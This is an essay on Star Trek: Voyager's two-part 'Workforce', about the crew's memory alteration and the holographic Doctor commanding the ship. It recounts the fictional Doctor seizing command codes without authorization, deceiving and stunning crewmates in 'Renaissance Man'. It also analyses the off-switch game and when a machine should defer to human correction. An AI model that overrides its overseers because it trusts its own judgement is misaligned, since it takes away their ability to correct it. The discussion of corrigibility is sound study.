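# Star Trek: Voyager's "Workforce" (2001) and the holographic Doctor in command

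## The series, the Doctor and the story of "Workforce"

"Workforce" is a two-part story from the seventh and last season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science-fiction series that began in January 1995. The UPN network broadcast the two parts on 21 and 28 February 2001. Conspirators on an industrial planet abduct most of the crew of the starship *Voyager*, alter their memories and put them to work in a power plant, where they are quite happy. Meanwhile, the damaged ship is under the command of its doctor, a holographic computer program.

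### The ship and its crew

The series is set in the 2370s. Voyager belongs to Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the Federation, an alliance of planets that includes Earth. In the first episode, according to CBS's *Episode Guide*, the newly launched ship sets out on a short mission to track a cell of the Maquis, an armed rebel movement. An alien being throws both Voyager and the rebels' vessel some 70,000 light-years across the galaxy, to the Delta Quadrant. The two crews combine and start for home, a journey that should take about seventy years. By the last season they are roughly halfway there and in regular contact with Earth, as The M0vie Blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Workforce, Part II* points out, so a story about settling elsewhere comes at an awkward time for them.

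Kathryn Janeway is the captain. Her first officer, Chakotay, used to lead the Maquis cell she was chasing. Tuvok, the security chief, is a Vulcan, one of a people who are taught to suppress emotion and can join their minds to others' by touch. B'Elanna Torres, the chief engineer, is half human and half Klingon. She and her husband, the pilot Tom Paris, are expecting a child. Harry Kim is still an ensign, the lowest officer's rank, after seven years aboard. Neelix, a trader from the Delta Quadrant, joined early on and does the cooking. Seven of Nine, born Annika Hansen, is a human who was absorbed as a child by the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings. Janeway took her in and separated her from the collective.

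### The Doctor

The ninth regular character is the Doctor, Voyager's Emergency Medical Hologram (EMH). In the series, a hologram is a computer program with a solid body made of projected light and force fields. Starfleet developed the EMH to give short-term help in sickbay, including standing in for a ship's medical officer, according to *Emergency Medical program*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia Memory Alpha. The scientist Lewis Zimmerman created the first version and gave it his own face. It held the medical knowledge of every Federation world and more than five million surgical procedures. It had little personality and poor manners, and its designers meant it to run for at most 1,500 hours, or about two months.

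Then the crossing to the Delta Quadrant killed the ship's medical staff. Kim switched the program on, and it became the ship's full-time doctor. According to Memory Alpha's year-by-year biography of the character, he could not switch himself on or off at first. Crew members barely listened to him and left sickbay without switching him off. Kes, a young woman who became his assistant and student, complained to Janeway on his behalf, and Janeway gave him partial control over his own activation.

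The Doctor kept adding to his program. By the third year, two years of constant use and the extra material (opera, engineering skills, personality routines) had filled his memory, and his program began to fail. He forgot how to treat his patients. The crew saved him by grafting part of a diagnostic program onto his own, but he lost most of his memories of those two years.

Until then, the Doctor could exist only where the ship had projectors, mainly in sickbay and on the holodeck, a room that simulates other surroundings. Later in the third season, during an adventure involving a stolen time-travelling ship, he acquired a mobile emitter, a small device he wears that projects him wherever he goes. This let him walk around the ship and join missions to other planets.

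*The Best of The Doctor*, a feature on the official *Star Trek* site, gives some idea of how far the Doctor has come from the 1,500-hour stopgap he began as. He has raised a simulated family and mourned the daughter, and has resigned his post to become a singer on an alien world before returning to the ship. A few episodes after "Workforce", he becomes a novelist, and his publisher argues that a hologram has no rights under Federation law. In the sixth season, he daydreams about commanding the ship, which leads Janeway to approve work on an Emergency Command Hologram (ECH), a version of him with command programming.

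### What happens on Quarra

Part I opens with Janeway reporting for her first day at the plant, and viewers learn only later how she got there. Jammer's Reviews, a *Star Trek* review site, counts this in the story's favour because the audience begins as unaware as the characters.

The events begin when Chakotay, Kim and Neelix leave on a five-day trading trip in a smaller craft, the Delta Flyer. About twelve hours later, Voyager hits a mine that floods the ship with radiation. Janeway orders the crew to head for the nearest habitable planet in escape pods and leaves the Doctor in command. The mine turns out to be part of a trap, and her crew end up on Quarra, an industrial planet with a severe labour shortage.

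Tuvok's flashbacks, described in Memory Alpha's act-by-act account of Part I, show what the Quarren do to the crew. In a Quarren hospital, Janeway receives a serum against radiation sickness, and then a doctor named Kadan begins to operate on her. Tuvok, lying in the same room, asks why, and Kadan answers that she has "Dysphoria Syndrome" and that it is perfectly treatable. When Tuvok tries to stop him, two guards hold Tuvok down and Kadan sedates him as well. Quarren medicine recognises the syndrome as a rare disease, but Kadan uses false diagnoses of it as a pretext for altering people's memories and sending them to the plant.

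The alteration is selective. Paris still knows his name and that he comes from Earth, but he believes that space travel makes him sick. Janeway remembers Earth as polluted, overcrowded and short of jobs. The crew keep their skills, which the scheme depends on, and the supervisor admires Janeway's qualifications in thermal dynamics and quantum fusion. DeCandido (2021), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, observes that they mostly keep their temperaments too. Paris loses his job at the plant within half a day and finds work in a bar, Torres is as prickly as ever, and Seven of Nine, now plain Annika Hansen, is well suited to her job as an efficiency monitor. Janeway, however, has lost her passion for science. Tuvok changes most. Without the Vulcan culture that restrained him, he roars with laughter at a colleague's joke and then explains it at length.

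They like their new lives. Janeway grows close to a colleague called Jaffen and agrees to move in with him. Paris befriends Torres in the bar, not knowing that she is his wife. The plant gives everyone regular "inoculations", supposedly against background radiation, but Kadan uses these to control them.

Tuvok is the weak point in the scheme. DeCandido attributes this to Tuvok's telepathy, which helps him break through the drugs. An injection triggers his first flashback to the hospital. He tells Janeway that they know each other from somewhere else, but she does not believe him, and he begins to skip his inoculations. When Seven of Nine confronts him about the three he has missed, he calls her by her Borg name and forces a mind meld on her. Guards drag him away as he shouts that they do not belong there, and Kadan treats him again. *Workforce, Part Two* (Green, 2004), a summary of Part II,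 describes him begging a junior doctor, Ravoc, to stop them from stealing his *katra*, the Vulcan word for something like the soul.

By this time Chakotay's party has found Voyager, helped to repair it and traced the crew to Quarra. A Quarren ambassador refuses to let Chakotay speak to them. According to TrekCore's *Workforce Part I Synopsis*, which reproduces the official site's summary, the ambassador insists that the crew are living safe and comfortable lives and that Quarra will use force against anyone who tries to disturb them. Chakotay therefore has the Doctor alter his face, and he and Neelix take jobs at the plant. None of their friends recognises them. They seize Torres in the street and get her to the ship for treatment, but Quarren vessels attack before Chakotay can follow, and Part I ends with guards closing in on him.

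In Part II, Yerid and Seven of Nine begin to investigate, though neither knows what has happened to Voyager. Yerid is a Quarren investigator searching for the missing Torres and Neelix. Seven has had flashes of another life since her contact with Tuvok. She discovers that 138 people, including herself and Tuvok, started work on the same day during a labour shortage, and that all of them had passed through the hospital's neuropathology division. Yerid's superiors take him off duty, but he keeps investigating. Seven goes to the hospital as a patient with disturbing thoughts, gets Ravoc out of the room and copies what she needs from his computer. According to DeCandido's account of Part II, she finds sixty-four case records of a disease that should be very rare.

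Ravoc now sees the pattern as well and confronts his superior, Kadan. "The true public health threat is the labour shortage," Kadan replies, as quoted in The M0vie Blog's review of Part I (2019), and he says his treatment "improves their lives and makes them better workers". He admits to making money from it, and adds that the Ministry of Health pays for his research and that the Director of Investigations sent him one of his patients, so there is nobody to complain to.

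That patient is Chakotay. He had hidden in Janeway's old apartment, told her that she is a starship captain and removed his disguise to show her that they belong to the same species. She half believed him, but she told Jaffen, who thought Chakotay was a manipulator, and the authorities soon took Chakotay into custody. Under Kadan's control, he sends Voyager a false message that draws it into an ambush.

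Seven of Nine, Yerid, Janeway and Jaffen meet in Paris's bar and compare the results of their inquiries. Seven and Yerid go to the hospital and free Chakotay and Tuvok at gunpoint. Janeway and Jaffen use a transmitter at the plant to call Voyager, and Janeway sees Torres on the screen in uniform, the first proof she cannot explain away. On her first day at work, Janeway had set off an alarm by mistake and almost overloaded the reactor core. Now she makes the computer detect a false overload, which cuts power to the city and to the shield that has kept Voyager from beaming its people up.

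The story leaves the extent of the conspiracy vague. Kadan boasts of friends in government but also says that only "a few trusted associates" know, and at the end the shocked ambassador promises all the victims treatment and passage home. The M0vie Blog finds the story's faith in Quarren institutions unearned. Jaffen came to Quarra voluntarily to look for work and has just become shift supervisor. He and Janeway say goodbye on the ship. Afterwards she tells Chakotay that life on Quarra "may not have been real" but felt like home, and that she does not regret that he came for her.

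### Writers, directors and a rejected pitch

Kenneth Biller and Bryan Fuller wrote Part I, and Allan Kroeker directed it. Biller and Fuller also devised the story for Part II, and Biller wrote the script with Michael Taylor. Roxann Dawson, who plays Torres, directed Part II, her second and last *Voyager* episode as director. In TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, she recalls the producer Rick Berman offering it to her as "another opportunity to fail". The production was fairly modest. According to Amy's notice *More 'Workforce' Information* (2000), the tavern, the plant and Jaffen's home were on one studio stage, and the city streets were on a back lot built to look like New York.

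Fuller had first proposed a much grimmer story, according to his account in the magazine *Cinefantastique*, which The M0vie Blog reproduces. It would have opened like *Titanic*, with the ship uninhabitable and everyone aboard taking to the escape pods. Oxygen leaks through tiny fractures in the pods, and everyone inside dies. The Kobali, a species from the sixth season that reproduces by reviving other peoples' dead, then find the bodies and give the crew new lives as Kobali. Chakotay, Kim, Neelix and the Doctor, who were away from the ship, must decide whether to rescue their friends or leave them as they are. Fuller laughed as he recalled the response, which was that killing off the crew like this would be "tasteless".

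Much of the pitch survives in the finished episodes, including the escape pods and the short list of people who are spared. The dilemma remains in a milder form, when Chakotay sees how content Janeway is and asks whether she has considered a more challenging job. But the Doctor's part changed. In Fuller's outline, he is off the ship with the other three and the ship is a wreck, so he has nothing to command.

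About six months before "Workforce", *Stargate SG-1*, a series about soldiers and scientists who travel between planets, had shown a similar episode. In "Beneath the Surface", the heroes work in an underground plant with false memories and no idea who they are. Memory Alpha traces both stories to *Metropolis*, Fritz Lang's silent film about a city that exploits its workers. DeCandido, who likes "Workforce", concedes that television had told the amnesia story dozens of times.

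### Whose memory changes

In this story, the Doctor has no brain for Kadan to work on because he is a hologram. The humans, along with Tuvok and Torres, lose their past and their purposes without their consent. The Doctor remains on the ship, keeps his memory and knows his purpose throughout. Neelix remarks in Part I that the others seem to have "been programmed to be happy". Oddly, this description fits them but not the Doctor, who is a computer program.

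The Doctor also works out how to reverse the treatment. Torres does not consent to the reversal either. She screams for help when Chakotay and Neelix grab her, and the Doctor sedates her while she struggles. His treatment differs from Kadan's because it gives her back a life she already had and because she accepts it once she remembers.

The contrast holds for this story but not for the whole series. Two seasons earlier, in "Latent Image", the Doctor discovered that Janeway had deleted part of his memory. The rewatch essay *Latent Image* (2021) recounts that aliens had shot Kim and another ensign, Jetal, and the Doctor had time to save only one of them. He chose Kim, could not stop asking himself why, and broke down. Janeway removed the memory to spare him. Her reason was kinder than Kadan's, and her patient really was ill, but she too decided what he was better off not knowing without asking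 him. After Seven of Nine objected that the Doctor was a person, not a piece of equipment, Janeway let him keep the memory the second time and helped him live with it.

Others altered the Doctor's program too. The captain of another Starfleet ship once switched off his ethics to make him extract information from Seven of Nine, and earlier in the seventh season Torres reprogrammed him to alter her unborn child's genes.

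## How the Doctor gets command, and what he does alone

The Doctor asked for the command programming to be added to his program. He plays captain in three episodes, and his authority has a different source each time. In "Tinker, Tenor, Doctor, Spy" (1999) it comes mostly from his imagination. In "Workforce" the captain gives it to him. In "Renaissance Man" (2001) he takes it because the captain's kidnappers force him to.

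### A request, a refusal and a bluff

Joe Menosky wrote the script for "Tinker, Tenor, Doctor, Spy" from a story by Bill Vallely. According to a 2018 rewatch thread on MetaFilter's FanFare, the episode's daydreamer was originally going to be Neelix, and the working title was "The Secret Life of Neelix".

In the finished episode, Torres leaves the Doctor out of a trip to a planet he wanted to see, and he files a formal complaint about how rudely the crew treat him. In it, Janeway finds a request to be made captain in a catastrophic emergency. The fan recap *Tinker Tenor Doctor Spy*, which takes its dialogue from the closed captions, records their argument. The Doctor says he should be able to advance according to his abilities, like anyone else on board. Janeway tells him he should know his limits. "My program can be expanded indefinitely," he answers. "I don't have limits." She reminds him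 that his first responsibility is sickbay, and he replies that multitasking is second nature to a computer program.

Janeway concedes that a backup captain is an interesting idea in principle, in case she is incapacitated and the command structure breaks down. But expanding the Doctor's program would take months. He says the crew's lives may depend on it someday. She still says no, and offers to pass the proposal to Starfleet's engineers when the ship gets home, which could be decades away. Jammer's Reviews says this sounds like a "thinly guised blow-off".

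Her reasons are the amount of work and his other duties. In this exchange she never argues that a hologram is unfit to command a starship, although the Doctor soon malfunctions in a way that gives that view some support. He has recently given himself the ability to daydream, as Hines (1999) explains in *Tinker Tenor Doctor Spy*, and when an alien spy taps into his program, he starts drifting uncontrollably from one fantasy to the next. In one, the Borg attack and kill Janeway, so he needs nobody's permission to take command. He orders the computer to activate the Emergency Command Hologram, his uniform changes automatically, and he destroys the Borg vessel with a "photonic cannon", a weapon he has made up.

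The spy, Phlox, works for the Hierarchy, a species of raiders who dread risk. He takes the daydreams for real events on Voyager, and his superiors plan an attack on a ship they believe a hologram commands. When Phlox discovers his mistake, he is too frightened to admit it. He secretly warns Voyager and asks the Doctor to pose as captain. According to TrekCore's *Tinker, Tenor, Doctor, Spy*, Janeway then remotely tells the Doctor what to say to the aliens. As the aliens order their assault, the Doctor tells Chakotay to activate the photonic cannon. Phlox reminds his commanders what it did to the Borg, and they retreat.

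The Doctor's first real turn in the captain's chair is a performance, with Janeway supplying his lines and Chakotay playing along. It still changes her mind about waiting for Starfleet, and she approves work on the idea.

### Janeway hands over the ship

The programming already exists by "Workforce", and Janeway uses it in a hurry. The mine has caused a systems failure in sickbay, and the Doctor has just moved his program to the mobile emitter when casualties start arriving with radiation poisoning. According to Memory Alpha, Janeway asks whether he can treat them, and he says he can only stabilise them while the radiation continues. She orders everyone to the escape pods but tells him to stay. She then activates the ECH, transfers all the command codes to him and orders him to vent the radiation from the ship. The crew will stay away until he has done so.

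The Doctor had offered to take command if the captain was incapacitated and the command structure had collapsed. Here the captain is still giving orders, but she needs someone to stay aboard when she and her officers cannot, and the Doctor is the only member of the crew whom the radiation does not harm.

She had reasoned in a similar way in 2371, the first year of the journey, when an alien being could take control of any living person aboard. Memory Alpha's article on the Emergency Command Hologram quotes her as concluding that the Doctor was "the only person on board we can trust at this moment". She transferred her command codes to him "until further notice", which he took to mean that he was in command, though she had not intended that much. Both times, she chose him mainly because the danger affected living bodies, not because of his record as a leader.

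His record might even have made Janeway hesitate. Earlier in the seventh season he had disobeyed her to help a group of holograms belonging to the Hirogen, a species of hunters. Later, in "Author, Author", a dispute over his novel goes before an arbitrator, and the crew argue that he is an individual. *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Author Author* (2021) lists their points, which include both the ECH and the disobedience.

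Jammer's Reviews calls leaving him in command "a pretty smart course of action on Janeway's part". It clearly is for the ship, but it is bad for the patients. Janeway had once told the Doctor that his place was in sickbay, and now she sends dozens of people with radiation sickness away from their only doctor, with med-kits and the hope that a passing ship will help them. They end up with Kadan because they need a hospital. If she had sent the Doctor with the pods, Voyager would have been empty, and the next ships to arrive would have towed it away.

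### Alone in the nebula

Chakotay, Kim and the audience learn what the Doctor did alone only from his own account, as there was no other witness. Nothing in the episode suggests that he is exaggerating, although he once daydreamed about defeating a Borg sphere.

The Doctor is about to start repairs when an alien ship locks a tractor beam onto Voyager to tow it away. He hails the ship and identifies himself and Voyager. The alien captain is surprised, because his sensors showed no life forms aboard, but he refuses to let go. TV Tropes calls the attackers "salvage pirates", and the missing life signs give them an excuse to claim Voyager, since a drifting ship with nobody alive aboard looks like a wreck. If a hologram counts as somebody, the Doctor's hail removes that excuse. He later works out from their weapons that they also laid the mine that damaged Voyager, so the excuse was poor from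 the start.

Next he has Voyager fire its phasers, the ship's beam weapons, at the tractor emitter. Before he can escape, the aliens disable Voyager's warp engines, which it needs to travel faster than light. He disables the alien ship's engines so that it cannot follow. When two more ships approach, he evades them, hides in a nebula and finally vents the radiation.

Janeway ordered only that last step. The Doctor decided for himself to talk before shooting, and he chose his own targets and hiding place. Both targets were equipment, one holding his ship and the other able to chase it, and in Memory Alpha's account he stopped firing once the first ship was crippled. He was alone on a damaged ship with reinforcements on the way, and a tactician with no medical training might well have picked the same targets, so these choices aren't clear evidence of a physician's restraint.

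Hiding in the nebula keeps the ship safe but also traps it, because each time the Doctor tries to leave, he detects more ships than before. He sends out a homing signal for the Delta Flyer and encrypts it so that the hunters cannot follow it. Kim later remarks that the signal was hard to pick up. By then the Doctor has been in charge for at least four and a half days.

The Doctor uses the time to make repairs. *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Workforce Part I* (2021) points out that life support is not a priority for him because he does not breathe. An intruder alert reports two humanoids on the bridge. The sensors are too weak to identify them, so he goes up and orders them to stop what they are doing. They are Chakotay and Kim, in spacesuits. He greets them warmly and apologises for the lack of life support, saying he was not expecting anyone so soon.

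Leaving life support off was sensible with power so short, but it also shows how narrowly he had understood his orders. Janeway wanted the radiation gone so that people could come back, and if one of the pods had returned that week, its passengers would have found a clean ship that could not keep them alive. He has not heard from the crew, and his report mentions no attempt to find them. The search starts when Chakotay is back in charge. The four of them restore the main systems, adjust the sensors to detect mines and leave the nebula, and Kim scans 83 star systems before he locates the crew.

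### A crew of one

When the episodes were new, Jammer's Reviews asked, "Can one person fly a whole starship and fire its phasers?" and answered, "Apparently so, but never mind." Voyager normally has a crew of well over a hundred, and the series often shows them hard at work. If one hologram can fight off an ambush, viewers may reasonably wonder why the ship needs so many people.

Flying and shooting are the easy part, because the Doctor can do both by giving the ship spoken orders. This works for a few minutes of combat because the systems that carry out the orders are still intact, but it works much less well afterwards. When viewers first see him in the nebula, he is trying without success to restart the subspace transponder. The main computer is failing, so he has it switch to its backup processors. Then there is not enough power. He tries to take some from the replicators, which make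 the food, but the relays to the transponder have fused. The computer cannot bypass them, so he will have to replace them by hand.

Keeping a starship running takes far more people than steering it. Chakotay complains in his log that repairs are going slowly even with four people aboard. It is therefore plausible that the Doctor could look after the ship alone for a while, but much less plausible that he could get it home. The fight is harder to believe, because one damaged ship escapes three attackers who chose the place and laid the trap, and the only explanation given is that the Doctor is good at this.

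A second difficulty with the same scene is that Janeway could in principle have left Voyager to its computer and taken her doctor with her. The Doctor later boasts of more than two million tactical subroutines. Since subroutines are software, she might have loaded the tactical knowledge into the ship's large computer and told it to vent the radiation and defend the ship.

One practical reason not to leave the job to the main computer is that it was in bad shape. The Doctor was running on his mobile emitter, so he could keep thinking while the ship's systems broke down. He also has hands, which he needed to repair fused relays. The computer reports what is wrong and whether a given order is possible, but it offers no plan of its own, even when the exasperated Doctor asks it what he *can* do. He keeps proposing other ways to reach the same goal. Hailing the attackers and encrypting the signal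 so that only friends could find it took the same kind of initiative, and knowing many tactics would not have been enough.

This settles the matter only within the series, where ships' computers follow orders and holograms can act on their own initiative. The Doctor is himself a program, and the script gives no reason why Starfleet could not build the same initiative into the ship. The writers presumably preferred a captain who could sit in the chair and show annoyance.

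### What the order left open

Janeway orders the Doctor to do one job, but the codes she gives him control the whole ship. Memory Alpha's scene-by-scene account mentions no time limit, though the plan implies one, because the crew were to stay away only until the radiation was gone. Once he has vented it, the original reason for leaving a hologram in charge no longer applies, and he stays in command only because nobody has come back. The plan did not allow for that. Nobody reviews his decisions as he makes them, and the account mentions no instructions about how much force he may use, whether he should look for the crew or guard the ship, or what he should do when Chakotay, who outranks him, returns from his trip.

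In Janeway's defence, she was evacuating a poisoned ship. A captain who left a human lieutenant behind probably wouldn't have listed such things either, since she could rely on Starfleet training to fill the gaps. With the Doctor, Janeway had to rely on his new subroutines and on having known him for seven years, and the episode never explains what rules the subroutines contain.

Regulators have started to write such rules for real ships. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. IMO plans to work on a trial phase in December 2026 and expects a mandatory version by July 2030, in force from January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026). The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety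 Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), allows software to perform and even supervise control actions, but a single human master should be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre on shore if nobody is on the ship, but should be aboard if anyone else is. The navigation software may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, and the override should work immediately and independently of the system it overrides. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should enter a planned "fallback state" until secure contact returns. The code excludes warships, so it would probably not cover an armed Starfleet vessel. If it did apply to Voyager, Janeway would remain master in her escape pod and would need a working link to the bridge. The Doctor could not be master, but he could fly the ship for her,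 and hiding in a nebula might count as a fallback state.

A few months after "Workforce", in "Renaissance Man", the Doctor takes the same powers without authorization. Janeway is in a cell on a Hierarchy ship, and her captors are using her to force him to deliver Voyager's warp core, the reactor that drives the ship. According to *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Renaissance Man* (2021), he activates the ECH himself and transfers all the command codes to himself. Evidently he had kept the programming after Quarra but not the codes, and the ship's systems respond to his commands as readily as they did when the captain gave the order. He traps Torres behind a force field, ejects the core and shuts down the internal sensors.

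His motive is good, and it resembles the argument he made when he first asked for the job, that a life might depend on it. But Janeway has not authorised any of this, and he deceives the people who could have helped him. This time other officers are aboard to get in his way. Tuvok locks down the transporters, so the Doctor has to crawl to the shuttle bay through the maintenance tubes. When they meet there, Tuvok is not fooled by his disguise as a heavily pregnant Torres, but the Doctor gets past him with some unexpected acrobatics, stuns him with his own phaser and flies off in the Delta Flyer with the warp core in tow.

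## Sharing command with Ensign Kim, and giving it up

Janeway's order did not cover what should happen when Chakotay came back, and nobody on the ship raises the question. Chakotay is the first officer, so he takes over. The Doctor, who has had Voyager to himself for days, now does repairs, still wearing the red uniform of a commander instead of his usual blue.

The Doctor finds it hard to share command. While he is restoring power to the secondary engines, Kim calls him to astrometrics, the laboratory where Kim is scanning for the crew. The Doctor assumes that Kim wants ideas and suggests extending the sensors' range by linking them to the main deflector, which Kim has already done. He starts on another suggestion, but Kim interrupts to say that he called about his stomach. Kim picked up parasites from an alien drink on the trading trip, and the treatment the Doctor gave him days ago has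 not quite worked. Memory Alpha quotes Kim as saying, "Maybe all those command subroutines are compromising your medical abilities." The Doctor replies that sarcasm may be compromising Kim's natural charm.

On the bridge, the Doctor reports to Chakotay that he has repaired the fuel injectors, brought the engines back and "soothed Ensign Kim's upset tummy". Chakotay says "Good work" and sends him to fix some ruptured plasma relays on deck 10. The Doctor objects that, as the Emergency Command Hologram, he belongs in the command centre. Chakotay answers that they have to prioritise. Just then Kim reports that he has found the crew, and Chakotay leaves for astrometrics, putting the Doctor in charge because he is still on the bridge.

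Chakotay has the better of this argument. The ship is badly damaged and has only four people aboard, so a skilled worker who doesn't need air is more useful on deck 10 than in command. Chakotay still listens to the Doctor when they plan how to get into the city. The Doctor points out that bringing Voyager back into orbit might arouse suspicion and that the Quarren might recognise Chakotay, and Chakotay acts on both points. By this stage, though, little is left of the Doctor's command. *DVD, Voyager S7 (Workforce) (2)* (2026), a fan review, suggests that the return of Chakotay, Kim and Neelix effectively ended the need for it.

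### "Work it out"

The quarrel reaches its peak when Chakotay and Neelix are about to leave for the planet. Chakotay tells Kim to hold the ship at the maximum range of its transporters, which beam people on and off. The Doctor takes this to mean that Kim is in charge and asks why, since a command hologram with over two million tactical subroutines "outranks an ensign". Kim replies that he could tell the computer to erase them. The Doctor says this would waste a skilled leader for the sake of Kim's ego. Chakotay tells them to "work it out" and leaves.

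The Doctor has a reasonable claim to be the better tactician. He has the tactical programming and recently got the ship away from three attackers on his own. But tactical knowledge doesn't confer rank, so "outranks" is the wrong word. Memory Alpha notes that he isn't even wearing pips, the collar badges that show rank, although he wore them in his daydreams.

Kim does have a rank, though only the lowest, and seven years of experience on Voyager's bridge. Oddly, he doesn't mention the experience to Chakotay. He says instead that he could make the Doctor worse at the job, which suggests he would win a fight between them but not that he would command better. The threat may also be weaker than it sounds. Janeway gave the Doctor all the command codes, and Memory Alpha's account has no scene in which he hands them back. If he still has them, he might be able to lock Kim out of the computer first,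 though he never suggests it. He is less scrupulous in "Renaissance Man", where he drugs Kim with a hypospray and leaves him in the morgue while kidnappers are coercing him.

DeCandido calls Chakotay's order "lunacy" and the scene "an utter failure of writing". As commanding officer, Chakotay had a duty to put either the Doctor or Kim in charge, and DeCandido thinks a clear chain of command is more necessary with only two people aboard. David Sluss, in a review excerpted in Amy's *Belated Voyager Reviews* (2001), made it his "questionable order of the week". He wrote that Chakotay "doesn't exactly exude authority" and left a man desperate for promotion and an egotist to settle their own conflict.

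DeCandido is right about the numbers. Three people can settle a disagreement by vote, but two can tie, and near a hostile planet they may have only seconds to break the tie. Chakotay had also nearly settled the matter by giving Kim the holding order, and only needed to say that he meant it. In his defence, he expected to stay in touch. The Doctor had implanted transponders under the landing party's skin that gave them an open link to the ship, so Chakotay could have settled a serious dispute from the ground. That stops being practical once the Quarren attack and Voyager has to flee.

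### An off switch for the Doctor

Kim is threatening to use something like an off switch on the Doctor's command programming. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would have a reason to leave such a switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that may be good or bad for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

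If the human judges well, no option is better for the robot than waiting for her decision, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. This holds even if the robot is fairly sure of itself, since she might still catch a mistake. Only a robot that is completely certain has nothing to learn from her, and then any chance that she will judge wrongly is a reason to bypass her.

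Suppose that the Doctor wants to try a manoeuvre worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. If he simply goes ahead, the expected value is 6 - 4 = 2. If he lets Kim decide and Kim is always right, the value rises to 6, because Kim vetoes the manoeuvre whenever it would have gone badly. Now suppose that Kim misjudges with probability *e*, whether the manoeuvre is good or bad. A good one goes ahead with probability 1 - *e*, and a bad one slips through with probability *e*:

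0.6 × (1 - *e*) × 10 - 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 - 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so Kim could be wrong more than a third of the time and still be worth asking.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the manoeuvre is a mistake. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, and the Doctor's plans are more likely to be good than bad, he should defer exactly when Kim is wrong less often than he is. If the Doctor were right 95% of the time, Kim would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. The Doctor's side of the quarrel therefore makes some sense as a claim about their error rates. His two million subroutines are evidence that he is seldom wrong, and his remark about Kim's ego implies that Kim often would be. Kim's reply gives no evidence about either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the switch. Their example is a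 self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a big red off button. But Kim is a trained officer, and the Doctor, who told Janeway that he had no limits, is a poor judge of how often he is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that overrates its own judgement will be difficult to correct.

The calculations also depend on the robot's own estimate of how reliable the human is, so a robot that overrates its own judgement can decide not to defer. In its Model Spec of October 2026, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asks them to use judgement in cases that people did not anticipate. But it warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

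The game only loosely matches command of Voyager. It covers a single decision, whereas command is a long series of them. The robot can learn what is good for the human only from her, while the Doctor has sensors and a tactical database, and he can learn from one fight how good Kim's judgement is. Waiting has no penalty in the game, but it does in a battle. If the delay took away 1 point in the example, Kim would have to be wrong less than 30% of the time. A fixed error rate is also crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called their assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of human error.

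Kim's threat fits the game least well. In the game, the human responds to a particular proposal, so her pressing the switch is evidence that the proposal was bad. Kim makes his threat before the Doctor has proposed anything, and carrying it out would remove the Doctor's skill altogether instead of stopping one manoeuvre. If Kim deleted the subroutines out of pique, the Doctor would learn nothing about his own tactics, just as a robot learns nothing when lightning shuts it down, which is the original paper's example. The Doctor also clearly wants the captain's chair, unlike the robot in the game, which wants nothing for itself.

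### "Watch and learn"

The Quarren attack before either of them has conceded. The Doctor is in sickbay, trying to sedate Torres, and Kim has to raise the shields, so Voyager cannot beam Chakotay up. When Part II begins, the Doctor is on the bridge. Kim asks what he is going to do, and he smugly answers, "Watch and learn." As DeCandido recounts, his photonic burst gets Voyager away from the two ships firing on it, but five more are closing in. Voyager has to retreat without Chakotay and hide in a crater on a moon. Green counts this landing in favour of keeping the Doctor in command.

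For the moment, they have settled how to share command, and Kim lets the Doctor direct the fighting. The result doesn't prove much about who should be in charge, since the Doctor's tactics succeed against two ships and no tactics were likely to succeed against seven.

From the moon, two days' travel from Quarra, Kim reaches Chakotay through his transponder, on an unusual frequency that lets them talk at long range without being overheard. According to TrekCore's *Workforce Part II Synopsis*, Chakotay learns from the ship that somebody must disable the planet's shield grid before Voyager can beam the crew up. When he next makes contact, he says he is almost ready to do it and tells them when and where to enter orbit. Kim and the Doctor believe him and leave the safety of the moon. They don't know that Kadan has used a mind-control device on him and that Quarren ships will be waiting.

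Nearly everything about the call was genuine. Chakotay was using his own transponder and talking about a plan they had already discussed. The special frequency could keep other people from listening in, but Kim could not tell from it who was standing next to Chakotay. Chakotay's seniority made things worse. Anyone who controls the first officer also controls everyone who obeys him, and gains more control the more reliably they obey. In the example above, a Chakotay who always chose what was worst for the ship would have an *e* of 1, and deferring to him would be worth -4, so the Doctor would do better to act alone or do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, waiting for the human can only help if, on average, she is more likely to allow an action the better it is for her.

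The Doctor and Kim had some reason to be suspicious. The Doctor was treating Torres on board for what the Quarren had done to her memory, and they had left Chakotay alone in the same city with guards chasing him. The Doctor was best placed to wonder whether Chakotay might now have the same condition, but he didn't. Quizzing Chakotay about his past might not have helped, because Kadan's treatment can leave a good deal of memory intact. They could instead have kept their distance until the sensors showed that the grid was down, or arrived at a different time and place from the ones he gave them. Kim was fooled as well, so the mistake wasn't a case of a computer program following orders too literally.

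When the ambush comes, Kim has a plan. The Doctor asks what it is, and this time Kim says, "Watch and learn." He launches three escape pods with false life signs to make it seem that he, Neelix and Torres have abandoned ship, and leaves the Doctor alone on the bridge. When the Quarren ships lock on to the pods to tow them in, the pods explode and disable the ships. DeCandido also credits the Doctor with bluffing the "coyote", the smuggler captain who kidnaps the crew. Torres gets the transporters working and beams everyone up once Janeway has cut the city's power.

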